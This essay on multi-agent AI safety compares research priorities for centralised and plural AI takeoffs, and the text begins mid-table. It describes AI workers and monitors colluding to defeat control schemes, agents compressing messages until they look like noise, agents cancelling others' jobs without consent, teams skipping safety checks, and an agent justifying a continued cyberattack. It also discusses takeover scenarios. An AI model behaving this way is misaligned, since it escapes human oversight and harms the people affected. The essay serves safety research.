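| Market design | Agents trade inside a sandbox with monitored exits, under identities tied to legal owners | Covers only the agents that the developer sends to market |
| Agent safety | Each agent must stop on command, resist malicious instructions and pass alignment checks | Keeps nearly all its value |
| Monitoring | Independent overseers watch for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do | Depends on access to the developer's internal agents |
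| Regulation | Liability, insurance, international standards and limits on accumulating computing power | Depends on whether governments can still compel the developer |

Market design is the most distinctive layer. For example, an agent might have to deposit a bond before it accepts a high-stakes task, and lose the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. An agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeated existing entries, because clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

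Tomašev and colleagues also propose controls against runaway growth in capability. Firewalls between parts of the market would stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data. If a group of agents began to monopolise computing power, create new agents very quickly or improve suddenly on benchmarks, the system would quarantine them and limit their resources. In an emergency, overseers could switch off the tools that let agents modify themselves.

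These controls could slow a takeoff that happened inside the market. But a software intelligence explosion could happen on one company's own chips before its new agents traded with anyone, in which case it would not trigger any of the market's alarms. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because regulators can see and regulate the interactions between agents. However, only the owner can see the interactions inside a private data centre.

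Their measures against monopoly, unlike their other measures, could prevent a centralised takeoff. They aim to stop any agent, owner or group from amassing an outsized share of power and computing resources. The main difficulty is timing. If a developer is progressing at ten times the earlier pace, it makes five years' worth of progress during a six-month investigation. The framework also needs some central infrastructure for enforcement, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it. A developer far ahead of everyone else would be well placed to capture it.

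Tomašev and colleagues say that research on multi-agent alignment is crucial whether general AI first appears as a patchwork or as a single entity. This is plausible for agent safety and much of the monitoring, but less so for bonds and fees, which a dominant developer could afford to pay.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as competing sellers keeping prices high.

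A driving experiment in the same report shows how easily miscoordination can happen. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first learned to move right for an emergency vehicle and the second to move left. Although each rule was good on its own, together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

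Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the goals that lead to them. A rapid takeoff of any kind would therefore probably make conflict and collusion more important relative to miscoordination.

Centralisation affects the three differently. Miscoordination is most likely when a single owner deploys many agents on one task, so a company running its own takeoff would still have to deal with it. Conflict between owners matters less if one owner can overpower the others, but even a weak rival may be able to do a great deal of damage.

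Collusion can be commercial. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, according to studies that Hammond and colleagues cite. Collusion could also defeat safety measures inside a laboratory. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check or argue against another, and these plans fail if the two systems cooperate against the people in charge. A developer with no close rival would have particular reason to worry about this, because no outside AI of similar ability could check its systems.

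### Critch's argument that aligned systems can fail together

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that humanity could die out without any single system or person causing it. In one of its stories, companies automate their management because automated firms make decisions and deals faster. These firms increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run businesses. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. Replacing any one firm or its AI wouldn't help, since competition would push the replacement in the same direction. Critch concluded that researchers should study such processes as well as individual agents.

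This can happen even if each AI faithfully serves its owner. Suppose 100 firms can each use a process that earns the firm 1 unit and does 20 units of damage, spread equally over all of them. A firm that uses it gains 1 and suffers 0.2 from its own damage, so it is 0.8 better off than if it didn't, whatever the others do. If all 100 use it, each gains 1 and loses 20. Without an agreement between the firms, an AI that considers only its owner's interest will always recommend the process.

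Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents fall into this trap. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and a failure to plan ahead could explain some of the collapses.

Critics, including Paul Christiano, objected that the AI systems in Critch's story don't sound aligned. They argued that owners don't want to suffocate, so an aligned AI would warn them well in advance and help them negotiate a way to stop. A similar dispute took place in the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay. Its author thought that anyone who expects AI to be more dangerous than anything before it, even when it does what its operators intend, must support such a bold claim very thoroughly. A commenter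 answered that the damage civilisation can do to itself has grown with its power, as nuclear weapons show, and that no single technical fix would have removed those earlier dangers.

The critics are right about the most dramatic case, in which everyone loses and can see it coming, because well-advised owners would have good reason to make a deal. But the deal would need to be enforced, since a firm that secretly breaks an agreement still gains 0.8 in the example above. Critch's argument is also stronger when the harm is slow or disputed, or when it falls mainly on people who own none of the firms.

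A merger would solve part of the problem, because a company that owned all 100 firms would bear all 20 units of damage for each unit it earned and would stop using the process. But it would have no such reason to avoid damage that fell only on outsiders. Centralisation can therefore remove the competition that drives Critch's story while leaving most people with less influence over what happens to them.

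### Rules and sanctions for agents

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such agreements. The rules would sit outside the agents, in a public "governance graph" of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. One program, the Oracle, compares the agents' recorded actions with the rules. Another, the Controller, moves an agent to a more restricted state when it breaks a rule and lets it return after good behaviour. The agents' private goals don't matter as long as they gain nothing by breaking the rules.

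Whether it pays depends on the size of the sanction. If Δu is what an agent can gain by breaking a rule while everyone else complies, the sanction S has to satisfy

S > max Δu

where the maximum covers every agent. In the example of the 100 firms, any certain sanction above 0.8 is enough. If the Oracle catches only half of all violations, the sanction must exceed 1.6.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper. Pairs of AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, with prices falling as output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them. With no rules beyond the market itself, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. With the governance graph, 5 of 90 did (5.6%). Banning collusion in the agents' written instructions did not reliably reduce it.

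This is encouraging evidence that enforcement works better than instructions, though the setting was favourable because the Controller was stronger than both firms and neither firm could leave the market. The mathematical argument also covers only one agent breaking the rules at a time. Collusion involves at least two, and a group may gain more together than any member could alone.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than agents. A group of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together. With a governance graph, someone has to verify the graph only once and then keep track of the 1,000 agents. This saves less work than it seems to if someone must also check that no larger group can gain by breaking the rules.

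The approach assumes that the enforcer stays stronger than the agents and that the gains from cheating don't grow too quickly. A rapid takeoff makes the second assumption harder to meet, even when many developers advance together. If the possible gain doubles every month, a sanction that is certain to be imposed and starts at ten times the gain becomes too small to deter cheating in less than three and a half months. If one developer pulls far ahead, the first assumption may fail too. Others might then be unable to control that developer with a governance graph, even though it could still use one to control its own agents.

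### Spreading capability

Some people would rather keep power divided than rely on a single enforcer. If many companies, governments and members of the public have capable AI, they can find weaknesses in each other's systems, expose abuses and defend themselves. Releasing model weights, giving auditors early access to new models and sharing defensive tools all help them do this. Hammond and colleagues, whose report is mainly about risks, list greater robustness and more evenly distributed benefits among the potential advantages of a world with many advanced agents.

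AI systems can check each other only if they are similarly capable, or at least if checking a task is much easier than doing it. A three-month-old model can still find many bugs in a new model's code, especially if it has more time and computing power. A model is less likely to recognise a subtle plan by a system several years of progress ahead of it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might oversee stronger ones, but say that more research is needed on whether this is safe.

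Spreading capability also carries risks. More people can misuse powerful systems, and close competition can tempt developers to skip safety checks. If most defenders run copies of the same open model, one flaw can disable them all. These risks exist whether or not a centralised takeoff is likely. In a centralised takeoff, the main benefit of spreading capability would have to come early, from keeping rivals close enough that no developer gets far ahead, because releasing last year's model does little to close a gap that has already opened.

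### How far a dominant developer could escape outside checks

A sceptic of distributed safety can accept everything above and still object that a dominant system could ignore these constraints. A bond doesn't deter a company that can gain a thousand times as much by forfeiting it. Rivals can't expose a plan they don't understand or retaliate against a system that can defeat their defences. The developer may not need to trade if its agents can produce most of what it wants. Multi-agent safety relies on a balance of power, which would no longer exist in this scenario.

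The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead. A company that has packed three years of progress into one would be far ahead of other developers, but it would still need electricity, land, bank accounts and human staff. Market penalties might fail against it while ordinary law still worked, because a government could cut off its power or arrest its directors. The objection becomes much stronger if the developer also has a decisive strategic advantage, or if the government officials who would have to restrain the project are the ones running it.

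*AGIs as collectives* gives a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Even a developer that trained only one general AI would have strong reasons to run many copies of it and let them share what they learned, so a takeoff inside a single company would be carried out by thousands, or perhaps millions, of cooperating agents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI* that an AI chief executive could speak directly to all its AI employees, so the organisation would need far fewer layers of management than a human company.

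*AGIs as collectives* suggests that people might understand such a collective more easily than a single large system, because its members have to pass messages to each other. A commenter pointed out that if developers limit how much the agents can send, the agents may compress their messages until they look like noise. Retraining a collective could be harder, since a developer would have to work out which agents were responsible for the group's success or failure.

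The reply shows that a lone developer would need some multi-agent safety work, but not that this work could replace aligning the individual system. Copies of a misaligned model may all have the same wrong goal, and helping them cooperate would then make matters worse. The useful question is whether well-behaved agents become less safe when one owner puts them in a team.

### Why teams of agents act less safely than one agent

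*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found such an effect across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated the cause by comparing single agents with teams of nine on two software tasks. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, and the programmers could not message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The experiment covered five models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

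In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. They therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

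With three of the models, teams caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. The drop was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

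Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to about 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

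The 84% doesn't prove causation, because the experiment didn't assign those behaviours at random. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The attempted fixes give stronger evidence, since Srinivasan and colleagues changed the team's design directly. On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Nor did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable fix was to name a lead and also have the manager write a safety specification before dividing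 up the work. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the recommender task. When teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score.

These results matter for a takeoff inside one company, which would hand more and more research to teams of its own agents. Even if the company had thoroughly tested its model as a single agent, a team of agents might still behave carelessly, and people would have little opportunity to check the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which an agent justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

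A safety lead brings a team's behaviour back to that of a single agent, which helps only if a single agent behaves well. If the model is secretly misaligned, the lead is another misaligned copy, and it has permission to change everything. The experiments also used only Claude models, in teams of about a dozen agents or fewer, so they don't show whether one lead could do the same job for a thousand agents.

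### Agents that share resources

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a situation closer to the one most distributed approaches assume, in which each agent works for a different person. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a budget for AI computation, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. In each scenario, they compared a team of separate agents against a single coordinator agent that served everyone. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in each setting, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

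The coordinator did better than the teams in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Teams whose agents couldn't communicate achieved 7%. In the software queue, teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In the food and travel scenarios, the coordinator fulfilled one person's specific request about twice as often as teams.

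As the number of researchers sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything also fell, from 82% to 25% with one OpenAI model and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. The OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Different settings needed different remedies. A team lead who ranked jobs by value raised teams' performance above the coordinator's when 4 or 8 people shared the computing budget, but not when 16 did. In the clinic, better instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without those instructions. Appointing a lead hardly helped with shared orders. Agents were paying before they had read their messages, so blocking payment until they had read them worked better.

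A single owner could apply all of these remedies immediately, but, as Paliskara and colleagues emphasise, agents that meet by chance on the open internet have nobody to appoint their lead or change their checkout page. The results also modestly support central control, since one agent that knows everyone's needs can share things out better than many agents that each know one person's. However, the coordinator in these experiments had no interests of its own, and the case for dividing power is that a real coordinator might have them.

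Even agents with the same owner can get in each other's way, partly because copies tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the model Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. When each agent received a different number, the average rose to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, it fell to about 5.1, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, but agents running Haiku all kept choosing the same option. A company with a million copies of one model would have this problem on a much larger scale.

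### What survives centralisation

Research topics don't divide neatly into those that survive centralisation and those that don't, because most of them include work of both kinds.

| Topic | Still useful to a developer far ahead | Needs several powers of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Giving one agent in a team authority over safety | Deciding which company pays for a joint harm |
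| Collusion | Catching AI workers and AI monitors that cover for each other | Catching sellers that fix prices |
| Sanctions | Suspending the developer's own agents | Fining the developer |
| Shared resources | Dividing chips among the developer's research agents | Dividing markets or chips among rivals |
| Commitments | Making sure agents keep to an agreed plan | Credible promises between competing companies |

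The work in the middle column would be useful in a centralised takeoff, and researchers can test it now because companies already run teams of agents. The developer also controls the conditions under which its agents work. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that designers choose who can see whose messages, what each agent remembers and whether agents act in turn or all at once. If one of these choices causes a collective failure, the designers can change it without retraining the model.

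All of this work depends on the developer wanting its agents to be safe. A careless developer could ignore it, and a malicious one could use it to make a very obedient workforce. The work in the right-hand column is meant to guard against such developers, but much of it would be ineffective against one with a large enough lead.

In a takeoff led by one country's merged project, research on how AI-equipped states could make and verify agreements would lose much less of its value than research on bargaining between companies. A state whose AI is several years behind may still have nuclear weapons, or control important minerals or factories that the leader needs, so it can make threats and offers that a lagging company can't. The research on states would lose most of its value only if the leader's AI also let it neutralise the other state's weapons and do without its supplies.

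## Dividing safety work when takeoff is uncertain

Much safety work is useful in some futures and nearly worthless in others. Let p be the probability of a centralised rapid takeoff, and call any other future with advanced AI a plural world. The best division of effort between multi-agent safety and single-system alignment depends on p and on how much one more unit of each, such as a year of work by a research team, would reduce risk in each kind of future.

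### The break-even probability

Suppose one more unit of multi-agent work is worth a in a plural world and b in a centralised one, and one more unit of single-system work is worth c and d. The expected values are

multi-agent: (1 − p) × a + p × b

single-system: (1 − p) × c + p × d

and they are equal when

p = (a − c) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

Here a − c is the advantage of multi-agent work in a plural world, and d − b is the advantage of single-system work in a centralised one. If p is below the break-even value, the next unit should go to multi-agent work. If single-system work is better in both worlds, it should get the next unit whatever p is.

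The table works through two illustrative cases, in arbitrary units of risk reduction.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent work: plural, centralised | 3, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 |
| Single-system work: plural, centralised | 1, 4 | 1.2, 8 |
| Break-even p | 36% | 3.6% |
| Expected value at p = 1%: multi-agent, single-system | 2.98, 1.03 | 1.49, 1.27 |
| Expected value at p = 10%: multi-agent, single-system | 2.75, 1.30 | 1.35, 1.88 |

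In the first case, raising p from 1% to 10% does not change the choice. The evidence supports a p of 3% to 20%, all of which is below the break-even point, so a funder who accepts the values in this case does not need a more precise estimate of p. In the second case, the same increase reverses the choice, and the break-even point is near the bottom of the range.

The second case is also very sensitive to c, the value of single-system work in a plural world. If c is 1.0 instead of 1.2, the break-even p rises to 5.9%. If c is 1.4, the break-even p falls to 1.2%, and at 1.5 or above, multi-agent work is never the better choice. An error of 0.2 in c, in either direction, therefore matters almost as much as a fivefold error in p.

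Someone who thinks safety work matters only if AI takes over AI research should use a higher p, because they can ignore the futures where that doesn't happen. If the chance of automation by 2050 is 70%, the illustrative 8.4% becomes 12%, and the top of the range becomes 29%, which is still below the break-even point in the first case.

### What sets the values

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of work in a given scenario, and recommends weighing scenarios by both probability and leverage. It compares early and late arrival of automated AI research, but the method works equally well for comparing centralised and plural worlds.

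An additional person can contribute more in a neglected field, because the first people there can take on its most useful problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. The two groups it classes under multi-agent alignment have 11, less than 2% of the total. The figure of 11 is an undercount, because the analysis gives each organisation only one label and puts Google DeepMind's multi-agent researchers under a different one.

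A small field can stop being neglected quickly. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million with several partners. At $200,000 per researcher per year, the full amount would pay for 25 people for two years. Suppose the value of adding one researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. If the field had 60 people, growing to 85 would lower the values in the first case from 3 and 0.5 to about 2.1 and 0.35, and the break-even p from 36% to about 23%. If it had only 11, the same money would lower the value in a plural world to below 1, and single-system work would be the better choice at any p.

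Safety work is most valuable when nobody would otherwise do it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, market forces are likely to solve some multi-agent problems but not others. A company will pay to stop its own agents from getting in each other's way, but it has much less reason to pay for research on harm that its agents and a competitor's jointly cause to others.

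Timing matters because some safety work takes years to produce results. Forethought expects takeoff to be faster if it comes early, partly because AI companies can automate software research before chip production. Centralised takeoffs are therefore more likely to come early, so a ten-year project would mostly help in scenarios where takeoff is not centralised. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on early scenarios when trying to prevent an AI takeover. It suggests that funders should focus on scenarios around 2035, because funding takes longer to turn into useful work.

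A developer with a lead could delay its own progress to work on safety, but this would only partly make up for starting that work late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a scenario on judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%, and the leader could still stay ahead of its rival. In the same scenario, moving all of a developer's compute into safety research multiplies safety's share by 20 but speeds up safety progress by a factor of only 2.74.

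The value of preventing a disaster also depends on how good the future would be without it. Two Forethought researchers estimated that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if automated AI research arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people end up with all the power. A centralised takeoff raises the same worry. If the 54% difference applied to it, d would fall from 8 to 5.2 in the second case, and the break-even p would rise from 3.6% to 5.5%. The estimates are fragile, and the researchers say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

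The break-even formula works for allocating one more unit of work but not for dividing a whole budget, because each further unit of the same kind is worth less. Suppose that the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the amount already done, and that the values in the two cases apply when both fields are the same size. The best share for multi-agent work is then its expected value divided by the sum of the expected values of both kinds of work.

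| p | Multi-agent share, first case | Multi-agent share, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 54% |
| 3% | 73% | 51% |
| 10% | 68% | 42% |
| 20% | 61% | 32% |

Moving from 1% to 10% now shifts 6 percentage points of the budget in the first case and 12 in the second. On these assumptions, a field with 2% of the researchers is far below its best share in every row, so new money should go there first. That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic, because a field may also be small because it has few good projects or supervisors.

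Some projects avoid the problem because they are useful in both worlds, such as detecting when AI workers and AI monitors cover for each other. If one unit of such a project is worth 2.5 in either world, it beats both options in the second case at any p up to about 19%. Looking for such projects may achieve more than refining the estimate of p.

### Planning for the likeliest world

Bogosian's 2017 essay *Utopia in the Fog* argues for more work on worlds that no single agent controls. Bogosian accepts that a self-improving AI might come to control everything, but thinks nobody has shown that we should expect this by default. Research tends to bring diminishing returns. If superintelligence is too hard for one agent to reach before everyone else, it is probably too hard for three or four agents to reach first. Superintelligence would then be either widespread or nonexistent.

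That last step is doubtful. A few companies can be far ahead of everyone else while staying fairly close to each other, which is roughly the position in 2026. But a world with three or four leaders is still plural, and Bogosian's main argument doesn't depend on there being dozens.

The essay describes three dangers involving many competing agents: harsh competition in an economy of brain emulations, evolution towards agents that compete well but have nothing people value, and arms races between technologically enhanced people or AI systems. Bogosian thought these dangers had received far less attention than the danger of a single superintelligence and therefore deserved more of any additional effort.

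When a reader suggested a rough calculation, Bogosian replied that it wouldn't help, because the question depended only on whether these scenarios were more likely and more neglected than a local takeoff. Those two facts determine p and part of a, but not b and d (the values in a centralised world) or c (the usefulness of ordinary alignment work in a plural one).

The best exchange under the essay was about c. A commenter who also thought a single superintelligence unlikely said this has little effect on the importance of alignment, since people want their systems to do what they intend whether or not other systems exist. The commenter thought the main difference is that in a world with many systems, aligned ones have to perform nearly as well as unaligned ones, unless new institutions protect them from competition. Bogosian answered that if no system gains a decisive advantage quickly, developers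 don't have to get the design right the first time, because they can build many systems, test them and discard the bad ones. Institutions that govern many agents would be hard to replace, so they might have to be right from the start.

In the second case, Bogosian's view might imply a c of 0.5, which raises the break-even p to 11%. The commenter's view might imply a c of 1.5 or more, so single-system work would always be better. Each view is probably right about a different kind of alignment research. Theories about a system that must be perfect at its first activation lose much of their value when developers can test and replace systems. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users stay valuable, because rules for agents work much better if the agents mostly obey.

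Planning for the most likely world is also difficult because "plural" covers many different worlds. If four kinds are equally likely and a project helps in only one, its average value across plural worlds is a quarter of its value in that one. Bogosian answered that game theory doesn't depend on most details about the players, so its results should apply widely. This favours general work, such as how to verify agreements, over work that assumes a particular set of agents.

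Someone who expects slow, decentralised progress might also decide to postpone safety work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and resources already spent would no longer be available. This argument was reasonable when the agents in question didn't exist yet, but it is weaker now that researchers can run teams of agents and observe how they fail.

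### Planning for the worst world

The opposite policy is to concentrate on the centralised world because failure there would be worse. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75% in a centralised takeoff, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and 20% in a plural world. If p, the probability of a centralised takeoff, is 5%, the centralised world contributes 3.75 percentage points of risk and the plural world contributes 19. The centralised world would contribute more only if p exceeded about 21%. So the more dangerous world can account for less than half of the total risk, though each unit of safety work might still reduce risk more there.

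It is also uncertain which world is worse. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a safe outcome. If there are many systems, about 10% will be on humanity's side, and people might survive as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that a plural outcome is safer, unless AI systems are likely to fight long wars in which people could die as bystanders.

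The conclusion depends heavily on how many allies people need. If 20 systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance of at least one ally is 88%, but the chance of at least five is only 4%. The table shows what would happen if single-system alignment research raised each system's chance from 10% to 20%.

| What a safe outcome requires | At 10% each | At 20% each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
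| The single dominant system is aligned | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| At least 1 of 20 systems is aligned | 88% | 99% | 11 points |
| At least 5 of 20 systems are aligned | 4% | 37% | 33 points |

If people need five allies, single-system research is worth about three times as much in the plural world as in the centralised one. Plurality can therefore strengthen the case for ordinary alignment work. The figures also assume that the systems succeed or fail independently. If all 20 developers used the same flawed method, their systems might all be misaligned, and having many of them would add little safety.

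Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how one system comes to dominate. A leader permanently disables its rival if

attack time < lag + defence time

where each time covers both planning and carrying out the action. The length of takeoff cancels out because both systems need equally long for it. Suppose the rival is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The rival is ready after 18 days and survives. But a leader that has become ten times faster might need only 3 days to attack. The rival would then survive only if its defences were ready at least 12 days before it finished its own takeoff. Speed therefore matters after all if it shortens attacks and the lag stays the same.

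Defences for a plural world therefore have to exist before takeoff. One measure Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour is automatically finding and fixing software flaws. This would also make it harder for a single misaligned system to seize power, so it is useful whether or not takeoff is centralised.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic about a world with many AIs. It considers a scenario in which every AI obeys its owner, progress is fairly slow, and more and more people own systems that can improve themselves. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the most ruthless owner is the most likely to order an attack. The essay's author thinks a handful of government-controlled systems might coexist for a while, as nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely. A commenter objected that if a first attack can win, the earliest developer could also use that advantage to prevent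 the danger. The author replied that decent people might hesitate if doing so would be bloody.

This argument relies on attack staying easier than defence, and nobody knows whether it will. If the argument is right, a plural world may be only a stage before a violent centralisation. It would then be the most likely outcome and also close to the worst, and agreements to limit the number of powerful systems would be among the most valuable things to work on.

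People who distrust all estimates of p can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a world and the best anyone could have achieved there. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses worst-case regret to compare rules for dividing compute between safety and other uses. With constant returns, this method gives multi-agent work 36% of the budget in the first case above and 3.6% in the second. These shares equal the break-even probabilities because both balance the same two advantages.

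This rule ignores p, which is sensible only if nobody has any idea what p is. If p is 8% in the first case, following the rule loses about a third of the expected value. A range of 3% to 20% is wide but still informative enough to use.

A unit of effort can also go into lowering p. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% in a centralised takeoff and 20% otherwise, lowering p by one percentage point reduces the overall risk by 0.55 points. But some ways of lowering p cause other harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more AI projects would mean shorter lags, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them.

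### Observations that should change p

Better information about p is worth funding only if it could change the decision. It couldn't in the first case, but in the second, someone who thinks 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure could spend about 6% of the budget on finding out which is right and still benefit overall.

Much of the useful evidence is inside companies. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described data on AI's automation of AI research as limited, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence that METR saw later in the year. The table starts from the illustrative 8.4%, the product of a 70% chance of automation, a 60% chance of rapid progress and a 20% chance of a solitary leader. Each row changes one of these factors by a roughly estimated amount.

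| Observation | Factor that changes | New p | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closest rivals' best internal models are less than a month apart | Solitary leader: 10% | 4% | METR or a government institute with access to several companies |
| Those models are three months or more apart | Solitary leader: 40% | 17% | The same evaluators |
| The United States merges its leading projects | Solitary leader: 60% | 25% | The government or the press |
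| The leader keeps training but releases none of its best models for six months | Solitary leader: 30% | 13% | The company, its auditors or whistleblowers |
| Rivals copy the leader's main advances within weeks | Solitary leader: 12% | 5% | Company security teams and intelligence agencies |
| With compute fixed, far more AI labour hardly speeds up research | Rapid progress: 20% | 3% | Companies running controlled trials |
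| Each new model speeds up research by more per index point than the last | Rapid progress: 75% | 11% | Anthropic or OpenAI, with METR checking |

The changes should not simply be added up, because several of these observations could have the same cause. For example, rivals may fall three months behind because the leader has stopped releasing models.

No single row would reverse the choice in the first case. The second case starts from 8.4%, and only the finding that extra AI labour hardly helps would reverse the choice there. For a budget with diminishing returns, an American merger would have the largest effect, lowering the best multi-agent share from 69% to 58% in the first case and from 44% to 28% in the second.
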